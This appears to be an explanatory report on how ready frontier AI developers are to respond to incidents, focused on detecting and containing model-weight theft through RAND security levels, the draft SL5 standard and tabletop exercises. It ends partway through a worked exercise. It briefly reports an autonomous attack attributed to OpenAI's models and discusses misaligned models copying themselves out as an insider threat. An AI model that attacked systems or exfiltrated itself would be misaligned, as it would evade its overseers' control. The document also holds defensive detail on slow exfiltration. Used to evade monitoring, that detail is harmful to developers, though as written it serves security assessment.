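# Incident response readiness of frontier AI developers and how to assess it

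## What readiness means and what counts as evidence

Incident response is the work of detecting an actual or suspected break-in to an organisation's computers, escalating it to people with the authority to act, investigating it, containing the damage and recovering. Readiness is the demonstrated ability to do that work in time to limit the harm. It matters particularly to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, because a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model. Neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips and data centers, share the problem when developers' models run on their machines.

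### What a weight thief takes

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts billions of them until the model performs well, and they are stored in files that a computer can copy like any others. RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, assumes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a frontier model takes up terabytes of storage.

A thief who has a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) avoids the cost of training it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. Running a model of that period cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, according to the estimate RAND uses (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs chips and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND thinks an attacker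 might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

The developer also loses control over how the model is used. Filters, monitoring and account bans work because customers reach the model through the developer's servers. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said "those safeguards are gone" when anyone can download a model's weights. He was talking about weights that companies publish on purpose, but someone with stolen weights is in the same technical position.

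Unlike ransomware, which locks a victim's computers, the theft of a model's weights need not disrupt anything. The thief only copies the files, so the originals stay in place and the model keeps answering customers. Reading the weights is also normal, since servers have to load them to run the model, and an intruder using a valid employee account may look much like an engineer doing their job. The evidence of a theft is therefore mostly in logs that show which account opened the files, from where, and how much data left the network afterwards. A company that does not keep or review those logs could have its weights stolen and never find out.

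The size of model weights helps defenders, as RAND points out, because terabytes are harder to move unnoticed than a document. Two terabytes take about 27 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second, four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second, and more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second. The slowest transfer gives defenders far more time, but it moves only around 108 gigabytes a day, which may not stand out at a company that moves enormous amounts of data. Weights are at least stored in identifiable places. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which leaks through conversations and what people remember. A company can isolate weights as a discrete digital object and watch the routes to it.

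Few leaks or thefts of model weights are publicly known. RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, arguably two, and cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Alper's Reuters story about a congressman's letters to five AI companies, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, likewise reported that few cases of malicious actors stealing weights have come to light. This could be because thefts are rare, or because they are common and the victims have missed them. A government that had stolen a model would also have little reason to announce it.

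### Five stages and the clock on each

The standard American guidance on incident response is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) SP 800-61 Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It divides security work into six functions: three for preparation (Govern, Identify and Protect) and three for the response itself (Detect, Respond and Recover). Escalation, investigation and containment all fall under Respond. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues write that when the previous edition came out in 2012, an organisation could usually resolve an incident within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months.

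Nelson and colleagues set no time limits for any stage, but each stage has a beginning and an end, so an assessor can time it.

| Stage | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | the intruder commits the first unauthorised act | the victim recognises an intrusion |
| Escalate | the victim recognises an intrusion | someone with authority to act knows about it |
| Investigate | responders begin the inquiry | they know what the intruder reached and took |
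| Contain | someone with authority to act knows about it | the intruder has no access left and no more data is leaving |
| Recover | the intruder has no access left | clean systems are back in normal use |

The timed stages of incident response overlap in practice. Responders often have to cut off access before they understand what happened, and recovery can begin before the investigation ends.

The first interval, the detection delay, is the hardest to measure. A company can only work it out afterwards, by tracing the intrusion back to its first step, and it can trace no further back than its surviving logs. If an intruder got in sixty days before being detected and the company keeps thirty days of logs, it may well report a delay of thirty days or less in good faith. Detection also involves judgement. Monitoring tools produce many odd events, software narrows them down, and at some point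 a person or a rule has to classify some of them as an incident. Nelson and colleagues warn that the signs may be more obvious late in an attack, when the damage may be much larger.

Nelson and colleagues use "escalation" slightly differently from common usage, to mean adding resources or changing time frames. They call it "elevation" when a higher level of management gets involved. In a weight theft, it is important that the alert reaches someone who can order a shutdown. An analyst who spots the theft at three in the morning cannot stop it without the authority to take a revenue-earning service offline. At a neocloud, that authority has to be settled between two companies. Nelson and colleagues recommend that contracts with service providers specify who may act on whose behalf, including whether the provider may switch services off to contain an incident.

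The easiest mistake in an investigation is to underestimate the incident's scope. Responders may clean one compromised machine and close the case while the intruder continues from another. Nelson and colleagues call estimating an incident's magnitude one of the hardest parts of incident response, and tell responders to search other likely targets beyond the known ones. This search conflicts with containment, because containment can alert the intruder, who may then change methods or hurry. Some organisations let an intruder continue in a monitored decoy environment to learn more. Nelson and colleagues advise discussing this with lawyers first, and warn that the intruder could use the delay in containment to reach other systems.

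Recovery helps less after a theft of model weights than after other incidents. A company can rebuild its servers, change every password and replace hardware, which Nelson and colleagues say may be necessary against a very sophisticated intruder, but none of this retrieves the stolen copy. The outcome therefore depends on whether detection, escalation and containment together take less time than the theft. Suppose an intruder needs six days to get from a first stolen password to the weights and then half a day to copy them out. A company that takes seven days to notice cannot prevent the theft, however well it responds afterwards.

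### Why the stages multiply

Each stage depends on the one before it. Nobody escalates an intrusion that nobody has noticed. Suppose that a company has a 0.9 chance of detecting a given kind of intrusion, a 0.8 chance of escalating it properly once detected, and a 0.7 chance of containing it in time once escalated. The chance that all three happen is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504,

or about one half. Out of a hundred such intrusions the company misses ten, lets another eighteen stall between the analyst and the decision-maker, contains about twenty-two too late, and stops roughly fifty. Each of the three numbers sounds respectable on its own, which is how a company can give an honest and favourable account of every department and still lose the weights half the time.

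The figures are invented, and no developer is known to have published real ones. Raising detection from 0.9 to 1.0 lifts the total to 0.56, while an equal improvement in containment, from 0.7 to 0.8, lifts it to about 0.58. Effort therefore helps most at the weakest stage, at least if equal improvements are equally difficult.

The second and third numbers are each conditional on the stage before, so the calculation does not assume that the stages are independent. It does assume a particular kind of attacker. A careful intelligence service would lower all three numbers, so a readiness score means very little unless it specifies the attacker. RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, are partly meant to do this. The word "timely" also connects the stages, because a company that detects intrusions late has less time left to contain them. Slower detection therefore lowers the last number too.

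The risk of losing model weights depends on prevention as well as response. Suppose intruders get within reach of one company's weights in 10% of years, and its response stops 90% of them. At another company, they get that far in 2% of years, and the response stops half. Both companies have a 1% chance of losing their weights each year, but they need different advice. An outsider can learn little from a clean record about which company is which, because a year with no reported breach can result from strong prevention, good luck or a failure to detect intrusions.

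### Grades of evidence

Outsiders do not have these probabilities, only evidence of uneven quality. A company's statement requires them to take the most on trust, followed, in rough order, by a document that someone outside the company has seen, a discussion exercise, an unannounced live test and a real incident.

Statements are the easiest evidence to find. In *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, published by The Indian Express, OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann said that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. Five people familiar with the matter described years of internal warnings about lax controls. A reader cannot settle the disagreement from the article. Widmann, as quoted, gave no detection times and named no outside checker, and nobody can question the five because they are unnamed. Anonymous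 criticism is no stronger as evidence than official reassurance, though it probably errs in another direction. Safety frameworks, in which companies describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, mostly belong at this grade as well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and note that most risk management remains voluntary. A statement is more useful when it includes something checkable, such as a number of hours, because a later incident can then prove it wrong.

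An outsider who has read the actual response plan can check whether it names the roles that may disconnect systems, whether someone holds that authority at night, and whether the contract with the cloud provider matches the plan. If the plan leaves any of these unanswered, that is strong evidence of a problem. Good answers are weaker evidence of readiness, since a plan records what people intend to do and may be out of date, for example if a person it names has left. Nelson and colleagues describe a plan as a roadmap for putting an incident response capability in place, and treat tests and exercises separately as the way to find out whether the procedures are accurate and what needs fixing.

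In discussion exercises, also called tabletop exercises, those people talk through how they would respond to an invented incident. These exercises test escalation reasonably well, and can reveal that two executives each thought the other had the power to shut down a service. They don't usually test detection, because the organiser opens by announcing that something suspicious has happened, which sets the first number in the multiplication to 1. The times are also unreliable, since saying "we would revoke the credentials" takes a few seconds, while revoking them across thousands of machines may take much longer.

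The best evidence a company can deliberately produce of how well it detects attacks comes from unannounced live tests, in which hired attackers (a red team) attack real systems without the knowledge of the defenders on duty. These tests produce measured detection times, but very few of them. One success is weak evidence that a company catches 90% of such attacks, because a company that catches only half would also succeed half the time. To support the 90% claim at the usual 95% confidence level, a company would need to catch 29 comparable attacks in a row, and hardly any company runs that many tests. A single miss is more informative because it shows that a particular route works. The results apply only to the routes that the rules allowed and to attackers about as skilled as the ones hired.

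Real incidents avoid the artificiality of exercises, because the intruder follows no agreed rules and the decision to shut something down costs real money. But the public hears only about intrusions that were noticed and disclosed, so a sample of known incidents makes companies look better at detection than they are. The intruder may also differ from the kind being assessed. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced an autonomous attack in July 2026 and how OpenAI said days later that its own models had carried it out. This is evidence about how two companies detect and trace AI agents. Whether it also applies to a patient human thief copying model weights depends on how similar the two would look in the logs, which needs a separate argument. Companies also change their defences after a bad incident, so the evidence soon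 goes out of date.

These grades are not a strict ranking. A live test that stops at the first alarm does not involve the chief executive, so a tabletop exercise may provide more evidence about that part of the response.

At every grade, it matters who did the checking. Nelson and colleagues list self-assessments, third-party assessments and independent audits as ways to evaluate a response program, but the labels alone do not establish how independent a check was. An outside firm has fairly little independence if the developer pays it, chooses the scope and may keep the results private. The field is also small. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what AI security most needs. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming came second on cost-effectiveness and incident response playbooks third, while protocols for assessing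 and auditing AI companies came seventh on importance. Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, assessments and audits to frontier developers, and one of them, Dan Lahav, also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report. The authors disclose the conflict and say that RAND gave the disclosure to reviewers with no financial stake in the outcome.

The recommendations may well be right despite that. If they are, the field still lacks an agreed specification for a serious red-team test, and a developer that reports passing one could mean a two-day scan or a six-month campaign.

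## RAND's analysis of weight security

Discussions of how well developers protect their model weights often use the SL1 to SL5 scale from RAND's 2024 report. Each level assumes a more capable attacker than the one before, and some developers refer to the scale in their commitments. The report lists many concrete measures, including many for detecting and investigating a break-in, so an assessor can use it to learn what a prepared company should have. RAND did not investigate whether any company has these measures or would use them quickly enough.

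### How RAND made the scale

RAND relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts (its conclusion gives the number as 31). Eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies, six held other senior jobs there, and four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at such companies. Six were government national-security staff who specialised in information security, six came from the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. In total, 18 of the 32 worked or had worked at the kind of company the scale is for. The group is well suited to judging what protection would require, but less suited to judging how well the companies are doing.

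RAND used these interviews and published sources to list 38 attack vectors, the techniques an attacker might use to reach and copy the weights. They include exploiting unpatched software, stealing passwords, bribing employees, compromising suppliers and staging armed break-ins. RAND included a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully against real systems. Without such evidence, it included a vector if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts said attackers had already used it in secret.

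The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each of five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score reflects the chance that a single operation could use the vector successfully against an average tech company with only SL1 protections. The published scores are rough summaries of opinion, not true averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the relevant vector, then adjusted the lists after further discussion. For example, eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for the two strongest, so defences specific to those vectors first appear at SL4 or SL5.

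None of these scores measures detection. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, whether or not the victim noticed. RAND claims that most advanced persistent threats (skilled intruders who stay in a network for a long time) go undiscovered for years, but it cites a 2017 study of how long zero-day vulnerabilities (software flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about) stay secret, not how long intruders do. RAND's interviews are more relevant. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, though outsiders cannot check this claim.

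### Five classes of attacker

RAND labels its attacker classes OC1 to OC5, where OC stands for operational capacity. OC1 covers amateurs, along with more experienced hackers who attack many targets indiscriminately. OC2 covers professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort. OC3 includes famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can run more than 100 such operations a year.

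OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes such an operation as comparable to 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

The classes describe operations rather than organisations. A capable hacker group belongs in OC2 when it attacks opportunistically and in OC3 when it commits to a particular target. An intelligence agency moves from OC4 to OC5 when its government makes a particular model a top priority. A developer can therefore need a higher security level without having changed anything.

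OC3 includes both employees and outside criminals, which makes it an awkward class for assessing detection. RAND grouped them because defending against each takes a similar investment, though it acknowledges that the necessary measures only partly overlap. A criminal gang has to break in, which gives the company chances to detect it, but an employee may already have permission to use the weights. A company that catches gangs in an hour could therefore still miss an employee for months.

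Each security level corresponds to the attacker class with the same number. RAND says systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the relevant attackers, but an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

### What each level adds

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 should also have everything from SL1 and SL2. The table lists the main measures RAND adds for detection and investigation.

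| Level | Added for detection | Added for investigation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Alerts on suspicious logins; antivirus software and a firewall | A log of which account accessed the weights and when |
| SL2 | Integrated detection tools; monitoring software on devices that join the internal network; searches for non-compliant copies of the weights, unless the system blocks them | A record of every sensitive interaction that nobody can edit; visitor logs; tracking of all network devices |
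| SL3 | Automated alerts on unusual activity; human review of samples; decoys; frequent checks for intruders already inside | A protected reference copy of security-relevant software, to reveal tampering; an inventory of installed software |
| SL4 | Alerts on any communication outside a few well-understood kinds; ongoing checks of every device with access; monitoring that most employees cannot see | Logs that hardware protects from editing; physical and digital records of everyone who enters |
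| SL5 | Supervision of everyone with physical access; routine, rigorous device inspections | No new logging measure in RAND's overview |

At SL1, the security team may be one person. That person should be able to detect, contain and recover from a rudimentary breach, then review the logs, record what happened and fix the vulnerability. The team should also look for vulnerabilities at least once a year, but RAND doesn't ask for outside testing or an insider threat program.

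Most of RAND's recommendations on incident response are in SL2. The company needs defined protocols for detecting threats and alerting people internally, and enough money for a qualified response team. A qualified employee or outside firm must be on call at all hours. The company should report severe breaches, or suspected ones, to law enforcement. An accredited outside organisation must review the system and try to break in before the company treats it as secure, and the company should pay outsiders who report flaws. Its security staff test employees with fake phishing messages. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

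At SL3, the company watches for sudden increases in data transfer, unusually long connections and large outputs that don't look like text. It also adds up each user's activity over many sessions and everyone's activity over a given period, which makes it harder for a thief to hide by working in small steps or through many fake accounts. RAND also recommends honeypots, though many of its experts thought them ineffective. One example is a fake copy of the weights that no employee has any reason to open, so that any access triggers an alert.

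The SL3 insider program includes background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or sensitive systems. Employees learn what suspicious behaviour looks like and how to report it. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on cases where employees were convicted of exfiltration (moving data out without permission). In almost 40% of them, people had noticed something concerning before the arrest. Colleagues can therefore be a useful source of warnings, though in most of the cases there apparently were none. RAND also caps access, which would give investigators a short list of accounts to start from after a theft. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 may use an isolated network with direct access, and 20 may make copies.

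Red-teaming also becomes much more demanding at SL3. RAND calls for an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the system's design and code, and with employee credentials to imitate an insider. The company needs two independent layers of defence, which testers attack separately, and if either layer fails, they count the whole system as having failed. RAND also suggests that the company's own security staff approach employees as an attacker would and see whether they report it, which is one of the few measures on the list that tests escalation.

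At SL4, the company defines a small set of normal communications with the weight servers and treats everything else as suspicious until someone has explained it. This is practical only because SL4 also limits those servers to a few functions. Logs go through a one-way connection to a separate network, so an intruder who controls the servers cannot delete them. Changes to the code that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours, so other people have time to spot a malicious one.

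At SL4, RAND models its screening of people with direct access to weights on the US Personnel Reliability Program, which screens those who work with nuclear weapons. Employees also need to know how to report suspected illegitimate access outside the company, for example to the FBI if a senior official is involved. The red team must have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. Software inside the protected environment continually tries to copy itself out and contact the internet, while human testers look for other ways out. The security team grows from at least two dozen people, or 5% of the company if that is more, to about 100.

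SL5 relies mostly on isolation. RAND requires eight independent layers of defence, up from four at SL4, and a proactive search for unknown vulnerabilities. RAND's overview of SL5 adds no entries for monitoring or incident response to those at SL4.

RAND continues to add detection measures up to SL4 but adds few response measures after SL2. The higher levels do incorporate outside standards with their own incident response requirements. SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, a standard for contractors who handle sensitive government information, and SL4 includes FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud services. But RAND's own measures for SL1 to SL4 set no maximum time for noticing, escalating or containing a theft, although they do set deadlines for software updates. At SL3, critical updates must reach employees' devices within two days and production systems within seven.

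### What RAND did not test

RAND describes using interviews, reading and workshops. It does not mention auditing a developer, inspecting logs or timing a response. Many of the experts understood that companies had already adopted many of the measures, especially at the lower security levels, but RAND does not name the companies or describe checking this. It also leaves out planning for harm mitigation after a model's weights are stolen, which would be much of responders' work if containment failed.

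The experts also agreed less as the levels rose. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. At the highest levels, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously obstruct an OC5 operation. RAND says its lists are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Even a company that proved it had implemented every SL4 measure would have shown only that it followed one reasonable summary of divided expert opinion.

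The lists are better at revealing gaps. If a company has no one on call at night, or cannot tell which account opened the weights, it has a problem that physical security cannot fix. RAND similarly points out that attackers may steal the weights from a less secure copy even if the company protects its main copy very well.

### Where developers stand

Estimates of developers' actual security levels are much less reliable than the scale itself. In *Security*, a talk dated May 30, 2025 on the website of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart judged that most frontier developers were "just finishing SL2, getting solidly to SL3" (Thiergart, 2025). She said that a few of the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work and that some developers seemed much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that works with AI companies on security, so she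 was in a better position to know than most outsiders. But she presented this as her own estimate, noted that the information was not public, and described no audit or other verification.

The estimate looks generous for at least some companies, because Thiergart said in the talk that model weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND rules this out at SL2, where weights may be stored only on servers. Keeping weights on laptops also makes detection harder, because the logs on a well-monitored server will not show what someone does with a copy on a laptop.

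The estimate is also more than sixteen months old, and it gives each company one overall level, which would not show that a developer had, for example, SL3 storage but SL1 incident response. There is less doubt about SL5. RAND thought it was impossible in 2024, and in March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues were still trying to make it an option for developers by 2028 or 2029, so it would be surprising if any developer had already reached it.

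### The first SL5 standard

Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard, a preliminary draft from March 2026, turns part of RAND's top security level into specific requirements. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it with contributions from security staff at AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft is a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and specialised chips.

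Perhaps because of that focus, the draft has almost nothing on incident response. It adds requirements in ten of the NIST catalogue's categories, but not in the ones for incident response or for auditing and logs. It mentions general detection and response capabilities in a cross-reference in the section on preventing exfiltration. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 will need most of the controls in existing high-security standards, so they probably expect companies to take their response procedures from those standards. Still, nobody can yet use this draft to judge whether a developer would respond well to a theft.

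The draft does include some requirements relevant to incident response. Companies need an insider threat team that brings together information security, personnel security, legal, human resources and physical security staff, and that can suspend a person's access when warning signs appear. They must monitor people with more sensitive access more closely, though the thresholds for action are in a separate document. Systems must continually verify that the AI chips run only authorised code, and record the results in logs that reveal tampering. The draft also sets response times for physical intrusion alarms in secure areas, five minutes where sensitive material is accessible and fifteen where it is locked away, but it sets none for network intrusions.

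To prevent theft over a network, Thiergart and colleagues instead rely on a physical limit on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which they intend to work "even if attempts go undetected". If the limit works, copying the model takes months or years, so a company no longer has to detect and contain the intruder within hours.

How many months depends on how much of the model the thief needs. RAND warns that a thief could reduce each weight to 4 bits and still have a good model, and that for some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It advises defenders to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the stored size. For a two-terabyte model, that means 200 gigabytes. One of RAND's SL5 options allows at most 50 gigabytes a month out of the isolated network, so

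200 GB ÷ 50 GB per month = 4 months,

compared with 40 months for the full file. On an ordinary connection with no such limit, a slow transfer at 10 megabits per second would take under two days instead of more than eighteen. Calculations based on the full file size can therefore make a company's detection look much faster than it needs to be.

Thiergart and colleagues list the right limit as an open question, and they leave each company to decide how often to test whether data can get out. The method also depends on models being much larger than the outputs that legitimately leave the system. It does not cover the encrypted drives that companies would use to move weights between sites. For those, the company depends on physical safeguards and on two people approving each operation.

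Isolation also makes some parts of the response harder. An outside response firm cannot log in remotely to a network with no external connections, so its staff would have to come to the building, where anyone without the highest internal clearance needs a constant escort. A company that adopts SL5 would need to plan for this well before an incident, or its protections could delay the firm's work.

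Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager is responsible for accrediting its secure facilities. The draft lists as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. It also treats AI models that try to copy themselves out as a kind of insider threat, but leaves measures specific to misaligned models for later versions. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against states and such models to overlap substantially, which seems plausible for a limit on outgoing data but less so for background checks.

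### Thefts with no large file

A thief might want to steal a company's knowledge of how to build models rather than a model's weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied this problem in RAND's July 2026 report on algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. They identify 44 attack vectors and propose five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker as the earlier scale. Their scale also describes the protection a company would probably need, and it leaves companies to decide which insights are worth protecting.

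Some of these insights can be written in a few lines of code or learned from a glance at a screen. A thousand lines of code might take up 50 kilobytes, 40 million times less than a two-terabyte model, and would leave the network in 0.04 seconds at 10 megabits per second. Neither an alert for large transfers nor a monthly data limit would detect or prevent that. Network monitoring also won't detect someone remembering an idea and describing it to a competitor.

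Most of the timeline for responding to a weight theft is of little use when an employee passes on the contents of a document they had good reason to read. The company may never detect the first unauthorised act, because reading the document was part of the employee's work. Investigators can list everyone who opened the file, but they will struggle to show who passed on what was in it. There is no transfer to interrupt, and cutting off the employee's access protects only what they have not yet learned. The first real sign may be a competitor's product, and even that could result from independent work.

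Brass-Gershovich and colleagues emphasise compartmentalisation most, dividing up knowledge so that few people have the complete picture. This is a form of containment in advance, because it limits how much any one leak can reveal. It can also slow research, since researchers often make progress by talking to each other, and the top levels could require isolated facilities and restrictions on travel and remote work. A thief with an algorithmic insight still needs chips, data and skilled people to use it, so the harm will usually be slower than with stolen weights. But a developer with excellent defences against weight theft may have very little ability to detect theft of algorithmic insights, so an assessment should report the two separately.

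### Controls and outcomes

One objection to security levels is that they describe a company's controls, while readiness depends on how the company acts. RAND defines each level by the kind of attacker the system can stop, but then describes it through a list of controls, and only expert judgement connects the two. RAND presents no data showing that companies with the SL3 controls stop more criminal groups than companies without them. It also notes that US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

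The best argument for assessing controls is that outcomes are often impossible to observe in advance. Top-priority state operations are rare and secret, so a clean record is weak evidence of security. Inspectors can at least check controls before anything goes wrong. Some controls also limit the outcome fairly directly. If a cable can carry only 50 gigabytes a month, an inspector can measure that limit, and no intruder can get more than that through it in a month, however slow the company is to notice. RAND's lists include tests as well as equipment and staff, such as the repeated attempts at SL4 to get data out. Because RAND defines the levels by the attackers a company can withstand, a test can disprove a company's claim to have reached one. If a red team with the abilities of a criminal gang steals the weights, the company has not achieved SL3, whatever controls it has.

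This is a good defence of the levels as a guide to prevention. It works less well for incident response, where RAND mostly asks for protocols, funding and people on call. Two companies could both meet those requirements even if one would cut off a thief within an hour and the other would take three days. Adding response times to the existing measures would help. For example, without warning the staff on duty, an assessor could open the fake copy of the weights that RAND recommends at SL3 and time how long they take to notice, to reach someone who can cut off access, and to cut it off.

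## Tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise is only a discussion, so it is easier to arrange than a live test. Opening a fake copy of the weights without warning, for example, would test a company's staff and systems together, but it would interrupt people who are guarding live systems. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, a study of the response to a mass-casualty terrorist attack, cites recommendations to hold a tabletop exercise before any exercise in which people carry out the response.

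### How an exercise is built

For *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Hurley interviewed several professionals who run exercises. Howard Foard, of the technology company Booz Allen, asks clients why they want an exercise and looks for measurable objectives. "Improve our readiness" would be too vague to measure. A better objective would be to find out whether a neocloud's night engineer can reach someone at the developer who is authorized to disconnect the cluster, and how long that takes.

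The organiser then writes a scenario to suit the objective. For a weight theft, the organiser needs to know where the company keeps copies of the weights, how fast data could leave each place and which logs would record the transfer. If the scenario relies on a log the company doesn't keep, the players will solve a problem they couldn't have solved in a real incident.

A facilitator runs the discussion and reveals new facts at set points, so the players have to make decisions before they know everything. Some of these facts are obstacles. CYGNVS, which sells an incident response platform, recommends tool failures and time limits. Betsy Soehren Jones of the consultancy West Monroe mentions a chief information officer stuck in an elevator, a scenario that quickly shows whether anyone else has the authority to act.

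The players should be the people who would do these jobs in a real incident, including lawyers, press officers and at least one executive. If the developer rents its computers from a cloud provider, the provider's staff should also take part. Separate observers write down each decision, who made it, when, and on what evidence. CYGNVS recommends setting the success criteria beforehand, which makes it harder for observers to reward a discussion that merely sounded confident. Brian Donohue of Daylight Security told Hurley that many organisations have no clear aim for their exercises and end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons", with nothing measurable at the end.

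After the exercise, the organiser writes an after-action report listing what went wrong. Each fault needs an owner and a deadline, and someone should check the fix, preferably by including the same problem in the next exercise. An outsider can learn more from this list than from the fact that the exercise took place. If the same fault is listed two years running, for example, the company knew about it and did not fix it.

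### The CISA exercises

On June 13, 2024, the US government held its first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), an industry partnership set up by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), organised the exercise. According to CISA, more than 50 AI experts met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, to work through an incident involving an AI-enabled system.

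The companies CISA named include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI and several security firms. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice also took part, and CyberScoop (2024) lists Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies as observers. OpenAI was the only named company whose main business was developing frontier models. Anthropic, Google and neoclouds aren't on the list, though it ends with "other leading technology firms".

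CISA did not reveal the scenario at the time. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* described this as standard practice for tabletop exercises. CISA has since posted the scenario on its page about the series, *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The page lists four objectives, mostly about sharing information between companies and governments. One was to examine companies' response procedures in a "multistage AI incident". Neither the page nor the press release mentions stolen weights or gives response times, scores or a list of faults.

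The format would not have allowed much scrutiny of any one company anyway. Four hours split equally among 50 people gives each person less than five minutes, even without subtracting time for the opening and closing remarks. Companies are also unlikely to describe their worst weaknesses in front of competitors, customers and the FBI.

Clayton Romans, then associate director of JCDC, told Axios that the exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact at companies during an AI incident, and helped companies do the same with the government. This is a modest but real gain, since a developer that suspects a foreign intelligence service should already know whom to contact. CISA held a second exercise to test a draft playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that use AI, but it has not posted the scenario. It published the finished playbook, on collaboration between companies and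 governments, in January 2025. The playbook can help a company decide whom to tell about a theft, but reporting the theft to CISA does not cut off the intruder's access.

In the blog post *Thoughts*, josephtlucas, who appears to have taken part in the first exercise, praised CISA for running it but thought "information sharing" was too broad a problem. Cloud companies, software vendors and government departments have different information and different reasons to keep it private, and the group could include a company's customers and competitors. He suspected that companies had enough channels for sharing but held back because the risks seemed greater than the benefits. If he is right, another contact list would not help much, and companies would need legal protection or some other reason to share information.

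### Exercises in 2025 and 2026

Little public information is available about later exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, October 2026) reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. They expected it to be a large cyberattack, perhaps one that cut off banking, power or water. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "conducts preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios. Anthropic declined to comment.

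The planning Curi describes is mainly political, in particular educating members of Congress before they write new laws. The OpenAI spokesperson did not say whether any scenario involved stolen weights, who took part, or what the company changed afterwards. The statement is evidence that OpenAI holds exercises, but not that the company could contain a theft.

CISA has meanwhile turned to operators of critical infrastructure. In October 2026, MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises* reported that the agency was about to launch a tabletop program to help them isolate compromised systems and restore essential services. Restoring services is important for a water company, but it does little for a developer whose model weights have already been stolen. In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that the task force did not include CISA.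 It is therefore unclear whether CISA will organise another exercise for frontier developers.

None of these accounts describes an exercise on weight theft. Developers may well have held such exercises privately, and they have good reasons not to publish a scenario that shows where they keep their weights. But an outsider cannot give them credit for exercises they have not disclosed.

### A worked exercise

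The following exercise is invented, and a real one would use the company's own systems and contracts. Suppose a developer rents a cluster from a neocloud and keeps a one-terabyte checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) there.

| Hour | New fact | Decision due | Evidence needed | What the observer scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At 3 a.m. on a Saturday, the neocloud's night engineer reports that a storage server is sending data to an unknown address | Whether to declare an incident and wake someone who can order a shutdown | Which files the server holds; any approved transfer that would explain the traffic | Minutes until that person knows, with no credit for an email nobody reads at night |
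| 2 | An employee's account opened every file in the checkpoint while the employee was asleep | Whether to cut the cluster's outside connection, which would stop a training run | Who may give the order under the contract; what else uses the connection | Whether one person gives a clear order and the neocloud accepts it; whether anyone preserves the logs |
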